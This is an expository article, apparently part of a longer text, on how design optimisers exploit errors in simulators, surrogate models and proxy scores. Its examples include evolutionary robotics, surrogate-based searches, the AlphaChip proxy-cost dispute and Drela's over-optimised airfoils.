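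In one experiment, a small wheeled robot had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light was on, and turn to that side at a T-junction. Instead of simulating the junction, Jakobi's program moved the robot from the end of the first corridor to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. In the real maze, the opening to the first corridor would be behind the robot, but the simulation had a solid wall there, so Jakobi changed the sensors' response to that stretch of wall at random between trials. He also varied the corridors' length, their width (from 13 to 23 cm) and the robot's starting direction. The simulation took only about 300 lines of code, and controllers that scored consistently well in it also worked reliably on the real robot.

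The variation has to occur between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues had added a constant, unrealistically high level of noise within every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise, and they failed on the real robot because the noise was absent.

The method also requires knowing which parts of the simulation are wrong. Jakobi says identifying them is the hardest part, because many are subtle side effects of how the programmer built the model. For the solar collectors, randomly shifting the ray tracer's starting points between runs might have made some of the slivers unreliable. It would not have prevented the floating panels, because the simulator did not model weight and so could not vary it.

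Too much variation also causes problems, because the search finds nothing useful if no candidate can cope with the range of conditions. The right amount is hard to judge in advance, and Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) note in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics* that researchers still lacked methods for choosing suitable ranges.

Repeated trials are quick in a 300-line simulation but slow in most engineering simulations. Testing each stent in ten randomised versions of the reduced model would take 20 hours per design, longer than the full model took to simulate the original stent once.

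## Learned approximations of simulators

A surrogate makes large searches and repeated trials affordable, but it adds its own errors to those of the simulator it imitates.

To train a surrogate, engineers first simulate a set of designs x₁ to x_N. A program then adjusts the surrogate until its predictions ŝ(xᵢ) are close to the simulated scores s(xᵢ), usually by minimising the average squared error

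(1/N) Σᵢ (ŝ(xᵢ) − s(xᵢ))².

Engineers keep some simulated designs out of the training data and use them to test the surrogate. If the test error is low, they run an optimiser on the surrogate instead of the simulator.

Felten and colleagues simulated 13,824 designs for EngiBench's power converter and trained surrogates on 70% of them. A genetic algorithm then tried about 50,000 designs on each surrogate. At 0.66 seconds per simulation, each search would have taken about nine hours on the simulator.

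### Why a low average error is not enough

A symmetric wing section gains lift almost in proportion to its angle to the airflow, typically up to about 15°. Beyond that the flow separates from the surface, the wing stalls and the lift drops. A surrogate trained on angles from 0° to 10° can fit the data with a straight line almost perfectly, and it will also be accurate on test designs from the same range. But if an optimiser maximising predicted lift can choose any angle up to 20°, it will choose 20°. The surrogate predicts twice as much lift at that angle as at 10°, while the simulator would show a stalled wing.

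The simulator's score is the surrogate's score plus an error term:

s(x) = ŝ(x) + e(x), where e(x) = s(x) − ŝ(x).

The search maximises the predicted score ŝ and does not account for its error e. If the leading candidates have nearly equal predicted scores, the differences in e determine which of them is really best. Training does not keep e small outside the training data, so a high ŝ there may be mostly error.

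If the error is at most ε in either direction for every design the search can reach, the damage is limited. Let x̂ be the design the search returns and x* the one that is best in the simulator. Then

s(x̂) ≥ ŝ(x̂) − ε ≥ ŝ(x*) − ε ≥ s(x*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because x̂ scored at least as well as x* in the search. The true performance of x̂ is therefore at most 2ε worse than that of x*, but ε is the largest error anywhere in the searched region. The test error is an average over designs that resemble the training data, so it can be small even if a few designs have very large errors.

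Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, give a version of the formula for designs that must produce a target response u*. If F(a) is the simulator's response for design a, F_θ(a) is the surrogate's, and Δ(a) = F(a) − F_θ(a), then

‖F(a) − u*‖² = ‖F_θ(a) − u*‖² + 2⟨F_θ(a) − u*, Δ(a)⟩ + ‖Δ(a)‖².

The search reduces only the first term on the right. When that term reaches zero, the second does too, because it contains the same difference. Only ‖Δ(a)‖² remains, so a design that matches the target perfectly according to the surrogate misses it by exactly the surrogate's error.

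Yang and colleagues tested this on fluid seeping through a porous material, where the task was to find the permeability at each point that would produce a given pressure field. They trained a neural network on 6000 examples and followed its gradients from a random starting point. The resulting pressure had a relative error of 0.876. Following a network's gradients is also a standard way to construct *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to cause large errors. When the researchers searched only among materials that a generative model could produce, the error fell to 0.023. The difference was much smaller when each point could have only one of two permeabilities, with an error of 0.052 for the unrestricted search and 0.011 for the restricted one.

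### Good predictions that failed in simulation

The design goals for the power converter were an output voltage of a quarter of the input and little ripple, which is fluctuation in that output. The genetic algorithm searched for the *Pareto front*, the set of designs that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other. Felten and colleagues ran this search ten times, each time with a different ensemble of seven neural networks per goal, and averaged the predictions within each ensemble.

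Simulating the designs on the ten predicted fronts gave results that differed systematically from the predictions. For every front, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the predicted and simulated results came from the same distribution, with a p-value of 0.001, the lowest the test could produce. The test does not measure how much worse the designs were than predicted.

Ripple was the main difficulty. Diodes and switches can make it jump after a small change in a component, and only a few designs in the data had very large ripple. Averaging the seven networks' predictions cancels errors that differ between networks, but all seven learned from the same designs and could all be wrong in the same direction where those designs were sparse. Felten and colleagues did not use disagreement between the networks as a warning that a prediction might be wrong, so the experiment does not show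 whether that would have helped.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call this kind of failure the "optimization illusion". They design inductors and transformers, small metal loops on chips for 5G and car radar. They describe an optimiser that finds a layout with almost no predicted mismatch with the target, but a full electromagnetic simulation gives a mismatch far above zero. This can happen even if the surrogate is accurate on held-out designs. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves of an inductor's quality factor, which is higher when the inductor loses less energy, have similar shapes, but the peak is shifted just enough to miss the target. They do not report how large the gap between prediction and simulation usually is or how often it occurs.

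Song and colleagues' method penalises layouts that a second network scores as improbable, then checks the final layout with a full simulation. If the layout fails, the search restarts or continues with adjustments. In one test, the method reached a quality factor of 27.54 in about two minutes, while a genetic algorithm reached 24.88 in 29 hours. The two minutes exclude the time spent simulating the 5000 inductors in the dataset. They claim that the method eliminates the illusion, but their evidence is a few designs checked by simulation.

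### A measured gap in metal patterns

In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a search fails. They designed frequency-selective surfaces, repeating metal patterns that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Each pattern is a grid of 18 × 18 pixels, and its symmetry leaves 45 free choices between metal and empty space, which allows about 35 trillion designs. They spent about two months simulating 10,000 random patterns and trained a neural network on 8,000 of them. Its average test error was between 0.02 and 0.03.

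They then searched for patterns with one of two target responses: band-stop, which blocks a range of frequencies, or band-pass, which lets a range through. They used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards the best designs found so far. Each run recorded one leading design per round for 30 rounds and succeeded if at least one of these designs came within 0.1 of the target in the simulator.

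Most runs that used only the surrogate ended with a predicted mismatch below 0.05, but only 10 of 100 band-stop runs and none of the band-pass runs succeeded.

| Search method | Band-stop runs that succeeded | Band-pass runs that succeeded | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, group follows one shared best design | 10% | 0% | 35 |
| Surrogate, no shared best design | 28% | 99% | 36 |
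| Surrogate with some simulations, physics-based uncertainty | 45% | 100% | 158 |
| Surrogate with some simulations, ensemble uncertainty | 52% | 100% | 444 |
| Simulator for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1419 |

The jump from 0% to 99% came from a small change to the standard method: the group was no longer drawn to the single design with the best predicted score. When that score is wrong, the standard method gathers the whole group around a false optimum. Without the shared best design, the candidates stayed more varied, so the simulator had a wider range of designs to check at the end. The change helped less with the band-stop target, which was rarer in the training data.

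The next two methods simulated one leading design in each round and used the results to guide the search. They also moved candidates towards uncertain regions whenever two rounds had passed without improvement. One measured uncertainty by the disagreement between ten networks. The other used a law of physics: the electromagnetic field along the surface must be continuous across it, so the reflection R and transmission T, which are complex numbers, must satisfy

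1 + Re(R) = Re(T) and Im(R) = Im(T).

The network predicts R and T separately, so its predictions can break these equations. The uncertainty is the total amount by which they do:

|Re(T) − Re(R) − 1| + |Im(T) − Im(R)|.

This measure needs only one network. In searches without simulations along the way, using it to guide the search took 108 seconds per run, compared with 390 for the ensemble and 36 for the surrogate's own predictions. On the test designs, it indicated the actual error about as well as the ensemble did, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Any prediction that breaks the equations is wrong, but a prediction can satisfy them and still be wrong. The equations hold for every pattern, so a prediction can satisfy them even when it is the response of a different pattern.

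According to the paper's abstract, physics-informed uncertainty raised the success rate from less than 10% to over 50%. But in the results, it was the ensemble version that reached 52%, although the two versions did not differ significantly. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the uncertainty measures, because the study did not include a version that simulates leading designs without them. When no simulations were run during the search, guiding it with either measure did no better than using the surrogate's predictions alone.

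The run times do not include the two months of training simulations. In that time, the solver used in the searches could have completed more than 3000 runs without a surrogate. A surrogate like this saves time only if engineers use it for many different targets.

### Car shapes that passed the same check

In *CANTO*, Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) report a search whose results did hold up. They optimised the Ahmed body, a box with a rounded front and a slanted back that researchers use as a simplified car. A flow simulation of one body takes about 48 hours. They trained a neural network on 400 simulated bodies to predict surface pressure and friction, from which a program calculates drag and lift. The network works directly on the CAD geometry, so the optimiser can use derivatives of drag with respect to the body's dimensions.

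The search varied six dimensions, such as length and slant, to minimise drag, subject to a minimum volume, a maximum lift coefficient of 0.05, and the range of each dimension in the dataset. The researchers then ran the winning designs through the same flow simulation that had produced the data. The last column compares each design's simulated drag with the lowest drag of any body in the dataset that met the same limits.

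| Minimum volume (litres) | Predicted drag coefficient | Simulated drag coefficient | Difference | Reduction from best in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 80 | 0.1566 | 0.1586 | +1.3% | 15.1% |
| 90 | 0.1649 | 0.1685 | +2.2% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 0.1811 | 0.1817 | +0.4% | 20.4% |
| 110 | 0.2004 | 0.2026 | +1.1% | 12.5% |
| 120 | 0.2196 | 0.2241 | +2.1% | 13.4% |
| 130 | 0.2393 | 0.2371 | −1.0% | 10.7% |
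| 140 | 0.2586 | 0.2637 | +2.0% | 11.2% |
| 150 | 0.2790 | 0.2840 | +1.8% | 4.4% |

All the designs also met the lift limit in the simulation. Seven of the eight had more drag than predicted, as expected when a search favours designs that the surrogate overrates. The error was always much smaller than the improvement, so here the surrogate's score dominated the error term in the formula.

Staying within the range of the data does not fully explain this success, because the converter search did so too, and its surrogates learned from more than 20 times as many designs. Drag probably varies more gradually with a body's shape than ripple does with a circuit's components. Each flow simulation also provided pressure and friction at about a million points on the surface, whereas each circuit simulation provided two numbers. The check confirms that the surrogate agreed with the flow simulation,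 but any error in the simulation would appear in both columns.

### Keeping the search where predictions are reliable

A *trust region* limits how far the search may move from a design that engineers have already simulated. The optimiser finds the best predicted design x′ within a certain distance of the current design x, then simulates it. The program compares the actual improvement with the predicted one:

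ρ = (s(x′) − s(x)) / (ŝ(x′) − ŝ(x)).

If ρ is close to 1, the surrogate's prediction was accurate and the region can grow. If ρ is small or negative, the region shrinks. If the new design is worse, the search returns to the old one. This limits the effect of the surrogate's errors on the search, but every step needs a simulation, and the result is often only the best design in its neighbourhood.

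Yang and colleagues' generative model also restricts the search, but to designs that resemble past designs in general instead of those within some distance of a single one. This allows larger moves without further simulations. However, the method requires training a second model, and the search cannot reach good designs that this model is unable to produce.

An ensemble can also make the search more cautious. If its members predict an average score μ(x) and disagree by a standard deviation σ(x), the search can maximise the pessimistic estimate μ(x) − kσ(x). With k = 1, a design with a predicted score of 10 and a disagreement of 2 counts as 8, and ranks below one with a score of 9 and a disagreement of 0.2, which counts as 8.8. Expected improvement rewards uncertainty, which makes sense if a simulation follows immediately and corrects the surrogate. Pessimism is better for choosing a final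 design without further simulations. An ensemble requires training and running several models, and it does not protect against mistakes that all of them make. A large k also rules out good designs that are unusual.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built the pessimism into a single model in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Their problem was to find a better design from a fixed dataset, with no new evaluations during the search. During training, the program repeatedly searches the unfinished surrogate for designs with high predictions, then adds a penalty to the training error:

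α × (average prediction for the designs found − average prediction for the training designs).

Training therefore lowers the predictions for designs that an optimiser would select, unless the data support those predictions. The method needs no ensemble, but the repeated searches slow training. The penalty also cannot distinguish an overestimate from a real improvement, so a large α keeps the search close to known designs, while a small α gives little protection against overestimates. The right α is hard to determine without new evaluations.

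Another remedy is *abstention*, where a model gives no answer when it is unlikely to be right. De Campos and colleagues use a measure called Zero-Deviation, among others, to decide when to abstain. In their model, every training path ends with the entries for performance at zero. If a generated path ends with those entries far from zero, the case is unlike the model's training data and the program can discard the design. The measure needs no extra run of the network because generation already produces those entries. In their tests, Zero-Deviation and a second measure detected unreliable designs better than an ensemble did. Somebody still has to choose the threshold for discarding designs, and an engineer who asks for something unprecedented may get no design.

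The most direct remedy is to simulate the leading designs, add the results to the training data, retrain the surrogate and search again. Once the data include a false optimum, the surrogate learns its true score and the next search goes elsewhere, possibly to another false optimum. Each round requires more simulations and a retraining, but the simulations are run on the designs for which accurate predictions matter most. Felten and colleagues suggest such a loop for the converter, with extra samples near the points where switching changes the circuit's behaviour.

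Engineers can also choose better training data before the search starts. Song and colleagues picked half of their designs at random and the other half because their predicted performance was unlike anything already in the dataset. This mix covers more of the rare, extreme results that optimisers search for, though choosing the designs takes extra computation.

### A second model that the search never uses

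If simulations are too slow or do not exist, a second model can show whether the search is exploiting the first. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) used this method for drug molecules in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*. They split molecules with known activity against a protein in half and trained a model on one half to predict activity. A search then generated molecules that this model scored highly.

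The researchers scored the same molecules with two control models that the search never used. One was trained on the same half of the data as the search's model, but with different random choices, and the other was trained on the other half. The score that the search was maximising rose well above the control scores, although all three should have risen together if the molecules were really more active. The gap to the first control reflects quirks of the model used in the search, and the gap to the second also reflects quirks of that model's training data.

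In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) later disputed the explanation. They found that the problem was in the predictive models, not the search algorithms, and that with better models the generated molecules also scored well on the controls. Under either explanation, the gap is a useful warning for engineers, because the high score depends on which model produced it.

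The method requires holding back data, which makes the first model less accurate. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than disagreement. Two surrogates trained on wing sections at angles below 10° would both predict high lift at 20°, because their training data includes no stalls. The second model must also stay out of the search, because engineers who repeatedly use its scores to select designs are optimising against it too, which makes it less reliable as a check.

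## Turning design quality into one score

A simulator returns several numbers for each candidate, such as mass, stress and cost, and somebody has to choose a rule that turns them into a ranking. That rule can rank designs wrongly even when every number is correct.

### Weighted sums and soft penalties

The most common rule multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results. The weights act as exchange rates between the quantities. If the search minimises a score that counts 1 point per kilogram and 0.1 points per euro, it will accept up to 10 euros of extra cost to save a kilogram, even if the engineer would not.

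A weighted sum can also rule out good compromises. Suppose three pumps have the cost and noise ratings (1, 9), (9, 1) and (6, 6), where lower is better. Someone who cannot accept either extreme would buy the (6, 6) pump. With a weight of w on cost and 1 − w on noise, that pump always scores 6. The better of the other two always scores 5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the (6, 6) pump.

A *soft penalty* treats a requirement in the same way, by adding an amount that grows with the violation. Take a lifting bracket that needs a safety factor of at least 2, which means that it can carry twice its rated load. Suppose the search minimises

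mass in kg + 10 × max(0, 2 − safety factor).

A 10 kg bracket with a safety factor of 2.0 scores 10. A 6 kg bracket with a factor of 1.7 scores 6 + 3 = 9 and wins, because its saving of 4 kg outweighs a penalty of 3. Doubling the penalty puts these two brackets in the right order, with scores of 10 and 12, but a 3 kg bracket with a factor of 1.7 would then score 9 and win. A *hard gate* would reject both lighter brackets, because it excludes every candidate that breaks the limit, whatever its weight.

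The shape of the penalty also affects whether the final design meets the limit. Suppose that near the limit, each 0.1 of safety factor adds 1 kg of material. A penalty proportional to the violation v keeps the search at the limit if its weight is above 10. Many programs use a squared penalty, rv², because its derivative has no jump, but this penalty is almost zero for small violations. The search then minimises −10v + rv² and settles at v = 5/r, so with r = 100 the finished bracket has a safety factor of 1.95 instead of the required 2.

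### Gates, priorities and Pareto fronts

A design that fails a gate is rejected however well it performs, but a gate gives the search less guidance. All rejected candidates are rated equally bad, so a search that starts among them has no information about which changes would bring a design closer to passing.

A *lexicographic* order ranks candidates by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. Many evolutionary programs use such an order to improve on a plain pass/fail gate. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one, two feasible candidates are ranked by score, and two infeasible ones are ranked by how far they miss the limits. This guides the search towards feasible designs without letting good performance make up for a violation. A lexicographic order is often too strict for ordinary objectives such as mass and cost. If mass comes first, a bracket that is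 one gram lighter wins even at ten times the price, unless differences that small are defined as ties.

A Pareto front, like the one in the power-converter study, needs no exchange rates between objectives. It keeps the (6, 6) pump, and a person chooses after seeing which trade-offs are available. But fronts grow quickly with the number of objectives. Of 100 random designs with unrelated objectives, about 5 are on the front with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. Some of these designs are on the front only because they score best on one objective, even though they are useless on the others.

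If the safety factor is one of the objectives, the Pareto front will also contain unsafe designs. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* lists measures of constraint satisfaction separately from measures of performance. One constraint measure is the signed distance to a limit, which also shows how much margin a design has.

### Peaks, percentiles and totals

Many simulations produce a value for every point or part of a design, and the evaluator has to reduce these to one number. A peak value shows how bad the worst place is, but not how many others are nearly as bad. A percentile, such as the stent's Q, does not reflect how bad the worst few places are.

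Chip designers use several measures of timing for this reason. The *slack* of a signal path is the time available minus the time the signal takes, so negative slack means the signal arrives late. *Worst negative slack* (WNS) is the slack of the latest path, and *total negative slack* (TNS) is the sum of the slack of all late paths. Suppose one chip has a single path 100 picoseconds (ps) late, and another has a thousand paths each 90 ps late. The second chip has the better WNS, but its TNS is −90 nanoseconds, compared with −0.1 nanoseconds for the first. WNS determines how much the clock must slow down for the chip to work, while TNS better indicates how much repair remains.

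### The proxy cost in chip placement

A chip's layout usually begins with its macros, large blocks such as memories. Software then places the standard cells, often hundreds of thousands of small logic blocks, and routes the wires between them. Engineers get reliable figures for timing, power and area only after routing. *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021) notes that industry-standard tools take several hours to produce these figures, which is too slow for a program that learns from thousands of layouts. At three hours each, 10,000 layouts would take more than three years on one machine.

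Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google therefore used a proxy in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature* in 2021. Their program, now called AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. It places macros one at a time on a grid, and a simpler method then places clusters of standard cells around them. The reward is the negative of the proxy cost

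R = W + γD + λC.

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs parts of this calculation because Google's public code did not show them. W is the wirelength. For each net, a group of pins that must be connected, the program takes half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the pins. It averages this over all nets and divides by the chip's width plus height. D is the average density of the fullest 10% of grid cells. C is congestion. The program estimates how heavily the wiring uses each cell's horizontal and vertical capacity, then averages the highest 5% of these estimates.

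All three are quick to compute, and each is plausibly related to the final result. Shorter wires tend to be faster and use less power, and a crowded region may be impossible to route. But R does not include timing, and W is an average over all nets, whereas the clock speed depends on the slowest path. A local problem may also have little effect on C. A grid of 1000 cells has 2000 congestion values, and C is the average of the top 100, so if one of those rises by 1, C rises by only 0.01.

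The weights are also uncertain. The *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both γ and λ, while Google's public code has 1 for density and 0.5 for congestion. According to TILOS, the research institute that hosts Cheng and colleagues' code, Google engineers said they used 0.5 for both internally. Cheng and colleagues tried different weights with simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout. On one test circuit, lowering both weights from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced W by 13% but raised density by 25% and congestion by 21%. After a separate program had placed all the standard cells, the estimated wirelength was 11% higher than with the 0.5 weights, so giving wirelength more relative weight had made the wires longer. On a second circuit, the increase was 3%.

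Congestion can also have a hard limit, as in *MaskPlace* (2022), another learning-based method. Lowering the limit made the wires longer, and below a certain value the program could rarely meet it, because every net needs some wire.

### Does a low proxy cost predict a good chip?

Cheng and colleagues took layouts that AlphaChip's public code had produced for Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, and ran each through complete routing with commercial tools. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the proxy's ranking of the layouts with the ranking by final result. The coefficient is the number of pairs of layouts that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

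The 2023 study included only layouts with a low proxy cost, below 0.9. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, accepted by a journal in December 2025, repeated the test with a newer version of the code, a more modern chip technology and a threshold of 1.0.

| Final result | Correlation with proxy cost, 45 nm technology, 15 layouts | Correlation with proxy cost, 7 nm technology, 30 layouts |
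|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Standard-cell area | −0.010 | 0.058 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total negative slack | 0.048 | 0.090 |

If two rankings of 15 layouts are unrelated, their coefficient falls within about 0.38 of zero 95% of the time, so none of the 2023 values is clearly different from zero. With 30 layouts, that range shrinks to about 0.25. The newer results therefore show a real connection with wirelength and power, but for timing the proxy did little better than chance. A coefficient of 0.402 means that the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order.

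The updated study also lists nine further training runs on the same 7 nm design, made to measure random variation. In these runs, however, a lower proxy cost usually did go with better timing, with a coefficient of about 0.72 between proxy cost and the size of the total negative slack. Thirty layouts are better evidence than nine, but the difference between the two results suggests that a single coefficient for one processor is only approximate.

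The next table compares methods on BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in a commercial 12 nm technology. Slack is in clock periods, and wirelength is relative to the pre-trained AlphaChip's.

| Source of macro layout | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength | Worst negative slack | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.683 | 0.867 | −0.084 | −45.5 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.825 | 1.000 | −0.059 | −42.7 |
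| Commercial placer (Cadence) | 0.876 | 0.662 | −0.087 | −138.9 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 0.940 | 1.189 | −0.099 | −80.0 |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.002 | 0.751 | −0.098 | −143.9 |
| Human expert | 1.105 | 0.709 | −0.049 | −15.4 |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost but the best timing after full routing. Its density and congestion costs are the highest of any layout, yet its routed wires are not especially long.

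Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, looked at a simpler proxy, macro wirelength, which many newer programs minimise. It counts only the connections of macros and can be calculated as soon as the macros are in place. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, has 20 circuits, from small controllers to designs with more than 800,000 cells. They ran six placement programs and completed each chip with OpenROAD, an open-source set of design tools, using OpenROAD's own macro placer as the reference.

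WireMask-EA, an evolutionary method, had the shortest macro wirelength of the six, 35% below the reference, but its final wires were 10% longer than the reference's. MaskPlace had 68% more macro wirelength than the reference, yet it had the fewest late paths, 10% below the reference. AutoDMP, a gradient-based method with automatic tuning, shortened the final wires by 5%, but its total negative slack was 54% worse.

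The researchers found only a weak correlation between macro wirelength and final wirelength. An estimate made after all standard cells were in place predicted final wirelength very well, but final wirelength itself correlated weakly with timing, so a better wirelength estimate would not have solved the problem. In their results for Ariane, the rank correlation between macro wirelength and total negative slack across the seven layouts is about −0.62, meaning that layouts with less macro wirelength tended to have worse timing. AutoDMP's layout had the least macro wirelength and the worst timing. Wang and colleagues explain that the tools added fewer buffers (small amplifiers that help signals along a path) when they repaired its timing.

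### The dispute over Google's method

Most of the public dispute about AlphaChip has been over whether it is better than other methods, which is a separate question from whether the proxy predicts the final result. Google's original preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), judged the method by timing, area and power rather than proxy cost. On each of four blocks, the method's worst negative slack was better than that of human experts, but its total negative slack was worse on two. The method took less than six hours, while the experts could take weeks.

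The 2023 study by Cheng and colleagues was less favourable to AlphaChip. Simulated annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of six cases, and human experts produced better final results on the larger designs. But AlphaChip had better total negative slack than simulated annealing in four of the six, so the method that minimised the proxy better often did worse on timing.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the study had not run the method as published. They said it had skipped pre-training, which lets AlphaChip learn from other chips before starting on a new one. They also said it had used one-twentieth as many programs to collect training experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and chosen test circuits unlike modern chips. They added that Alphabet had used AlphaChip's layouts in its own advanced chips.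 These objections are serious, because an undertrained method will look worse than it is. Production use shows that AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse, since engineers and commercial tools also shape the finished chip.

The updated study responds to most of these points. Cheng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained model, doubled the training iterations, raised the number of experience collectors from 26 to 256 and added 7 nm designs. They still used eight graphics processors, citing a paper in which Google researchers recommend that set-up, and 256 collectors is about half the number that Google's complaint implies. Pre-training helped. On an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained model reached a proxy cost of 0.707 in 189 hours. Simulated annealing reached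 a lower proxy cost, 0.693, in 10 hours without graphics processors.

They conclude overall that simulated annealing and human experts remain superior, and they know of no published independent reproduction of Google's claims as of November 2025. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Cheng and Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the rival methods. The updated study, which came out after Google's reply, is still the stronger evidence on public test circuits because its code and data are open and it was peer reviewed. It remains hard for outsiders to check how AlphaChip performs on Google's own chips with Google's computing resources.

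Most of Google's objections concern how well the program was trained. More training would lower the proxy cost, but it would not make the proxy predict timing any better. The objection that the circuits were unrepresentative also applies to how well the proxy predicts timing, since the rank correlations come from a single processor design.

### Testing a proxy before optimising it

A proxy can rank designs well overall and still misorder the best ones, which are the ones the search has to choose between. Suppose a proxy ranks five good designs and five bad ones. It places every good design above every bad one and ranks the bad ones correctly, but it ranks the good ones in reverse order. Of the 45 pairs, 35 are in the right order and 10 are not, so Kendall's coefficient is (35 − 10)/45 = 0.56, which looks respectable. Among the five good designs alone, the coefficient is −1, and the search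 returns the worst of the five.

Engineers should therefore measure the correlation among strong candidates, before they commit to a long search:

1. Run short searches on the proxy, with several methods and random starting points, and keep a few dozen of the best candidates. Include good designs by people if there are any.
2. Put each candidate through the full evaluation.
3. Calculate the rank correlation separately for each final result that matters, because a proxy may predict wirelength and miss timing.
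4. Repeat some full evaluations after a trivial change to the design. If the final results shift as much as they differ between candidates, no proxy could rank those candidates reliably.
5. Compare the proxy's favourite with the best candidate in the set, which shows how much quality the proxy would have cost.

Evaluating thirty layouts at three hours each takes less than four days on one machine, far less time than running the full evaluation inside the search. The test should be repeated on other designs, and again after a long search, because the search may have reached candidates unlike those in the original sample.

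Even if the correlation is low, the proxy may still be useful for discarding poor designs. The contest described in *macro place challenge 2026* ranks all entries by the same proxy cost, with γ and λ at 0.5, and then puts the top seven through a full design flow. A gate rejects layouts with overlapping macros. Naveen Venkat, in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, reports that his team won the proxy ranking with an average of 0.9507, after testing 11.7 million changes in its logged repair runs alone. In one late version, congestion made up about 65% of the score and wirelength 8%, so the team concentrated on congestion. Some layouts had no overlaps in the team's own calculations but failed the gate when the official scorer rounded the positions, so the team added small gaps. Venkat gives no timing results for the winning layouts.

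Other recent work changes what the search keeps or what it maximises. *DiversePlace* (2026) collects varied layouts with similarly short wires, so that engineers can choose among them when they have better information. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that quality also depends on power delivery and the clearance around macros, and discusses learning the reward from expert layouts instead of writing a formula. Wirelength is still used, for example as the objective in *See it to Place it* (2026).

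Fully evaluating several candidates is safer than trusting the design with the best proxy score, but a good design can still be filtered out before it gets a full evaluation. In the BlackParrot comparison, a filter that kept five of the six layouts would have discarded the human expert's layout, which had the best timing.

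## Testing under too few conditions

An evaluator with an accurate simulator and a sensible score still tests each candidate only under the operating conditions that somebody chose. A wing flies at many speeds and weights, and a building must withstand wind from every direction. Each extra condition usually needs another simulation, so engineers often test only a few. The search then favors designs that do better under those conditions, even if they do worse under others.

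### An airfoil with a bump for every test

In 1987 Mark Drela of MIT designed the DAE-11, an airfoil (wing section) for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes his later attempt to improve it with a gradient-based optimiser. He aimed to reduce drag at the aircraft's expected *lift coefficient*, a measure of lift adjusted for speed, air density and wing area. A slower or heavier aircraft needs a higher lift coefficient, and Drela expected Daedalus to fly at values between 1.0 and 1.5.

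The first search minimised drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. With no limits on the shape, it soon produced an airfoil too thin to build. Drela therefore fixed the thickness in two places, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the pitching moment, which is the airflow's tendency to twist the wing. Finding a suitable set of constraints took several attempts. The constrained search, with 40 free shape variables, reduced drag at that lift coefficient. Drela reports a 13% reduction, but the drag values he lists give 16%.

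He then calculated the drag at other lift coefficients. The reduction held only close to 1.25, and adding shape variables narrowed that range further. The optimised airfoil was considerably worse than the DAE-11 for an aircraft that flies at a range of lift coefficients.

The cause was a bump on the surface. On this kind of wing, the smooth airflow separates from the surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back, which leaves a pocket of slow air called a separation bubble. The flow mixes as it reattaches, which causes drag. The bump filled the bubble and reduced the mixing, but the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift coefficients, the air separated from the bump and formed a larger bubble. At higher ones, the flow became turbulent too early, which increased friction and soon led to a stall.

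Drela next minimised a weighted average of the drag at lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5. This airfoil had two smaller bumps, one for each tested value, and was still worse in practice than the DAE-11. With six lift coefficients from 0.8 to 1.6 and 90 shape variables, the airfoil had six bumps. Its drag still dipped at each tested value and rose in between, but much less than before. Over the lower part of the range, its drag was slightly below that of the DAE-11. But its strongly curved trailing edge and hollow surfaces would have been hard to build in such a light aircraft, so Drela would probably have needed to add constraints and search again.

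In the simulation, these bumps reduced drag through a plausible physical effect, unlike the checkerboards in topology optimisation, which had no real stiffness. Drela considers the optimiser's answers correct for the problems he set and blames the problem statement, but he adds that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six bumps.

He found a similar pattern with the RAE-2822, an airfoil for speeds near that of sound, where shock waves cause much of the drag. Minimising drag at Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound) eliminated the shock and reduced drag by 37%, but drag rose considerably at lower speeds. Testing at four speeds produced an attractive improvement over the original, although the surface still had a slight bump at each of the four shock positions. *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic optimisers, still includes the six-condition version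 of the Daedalus problem, with the DAE-11 as the expert design.

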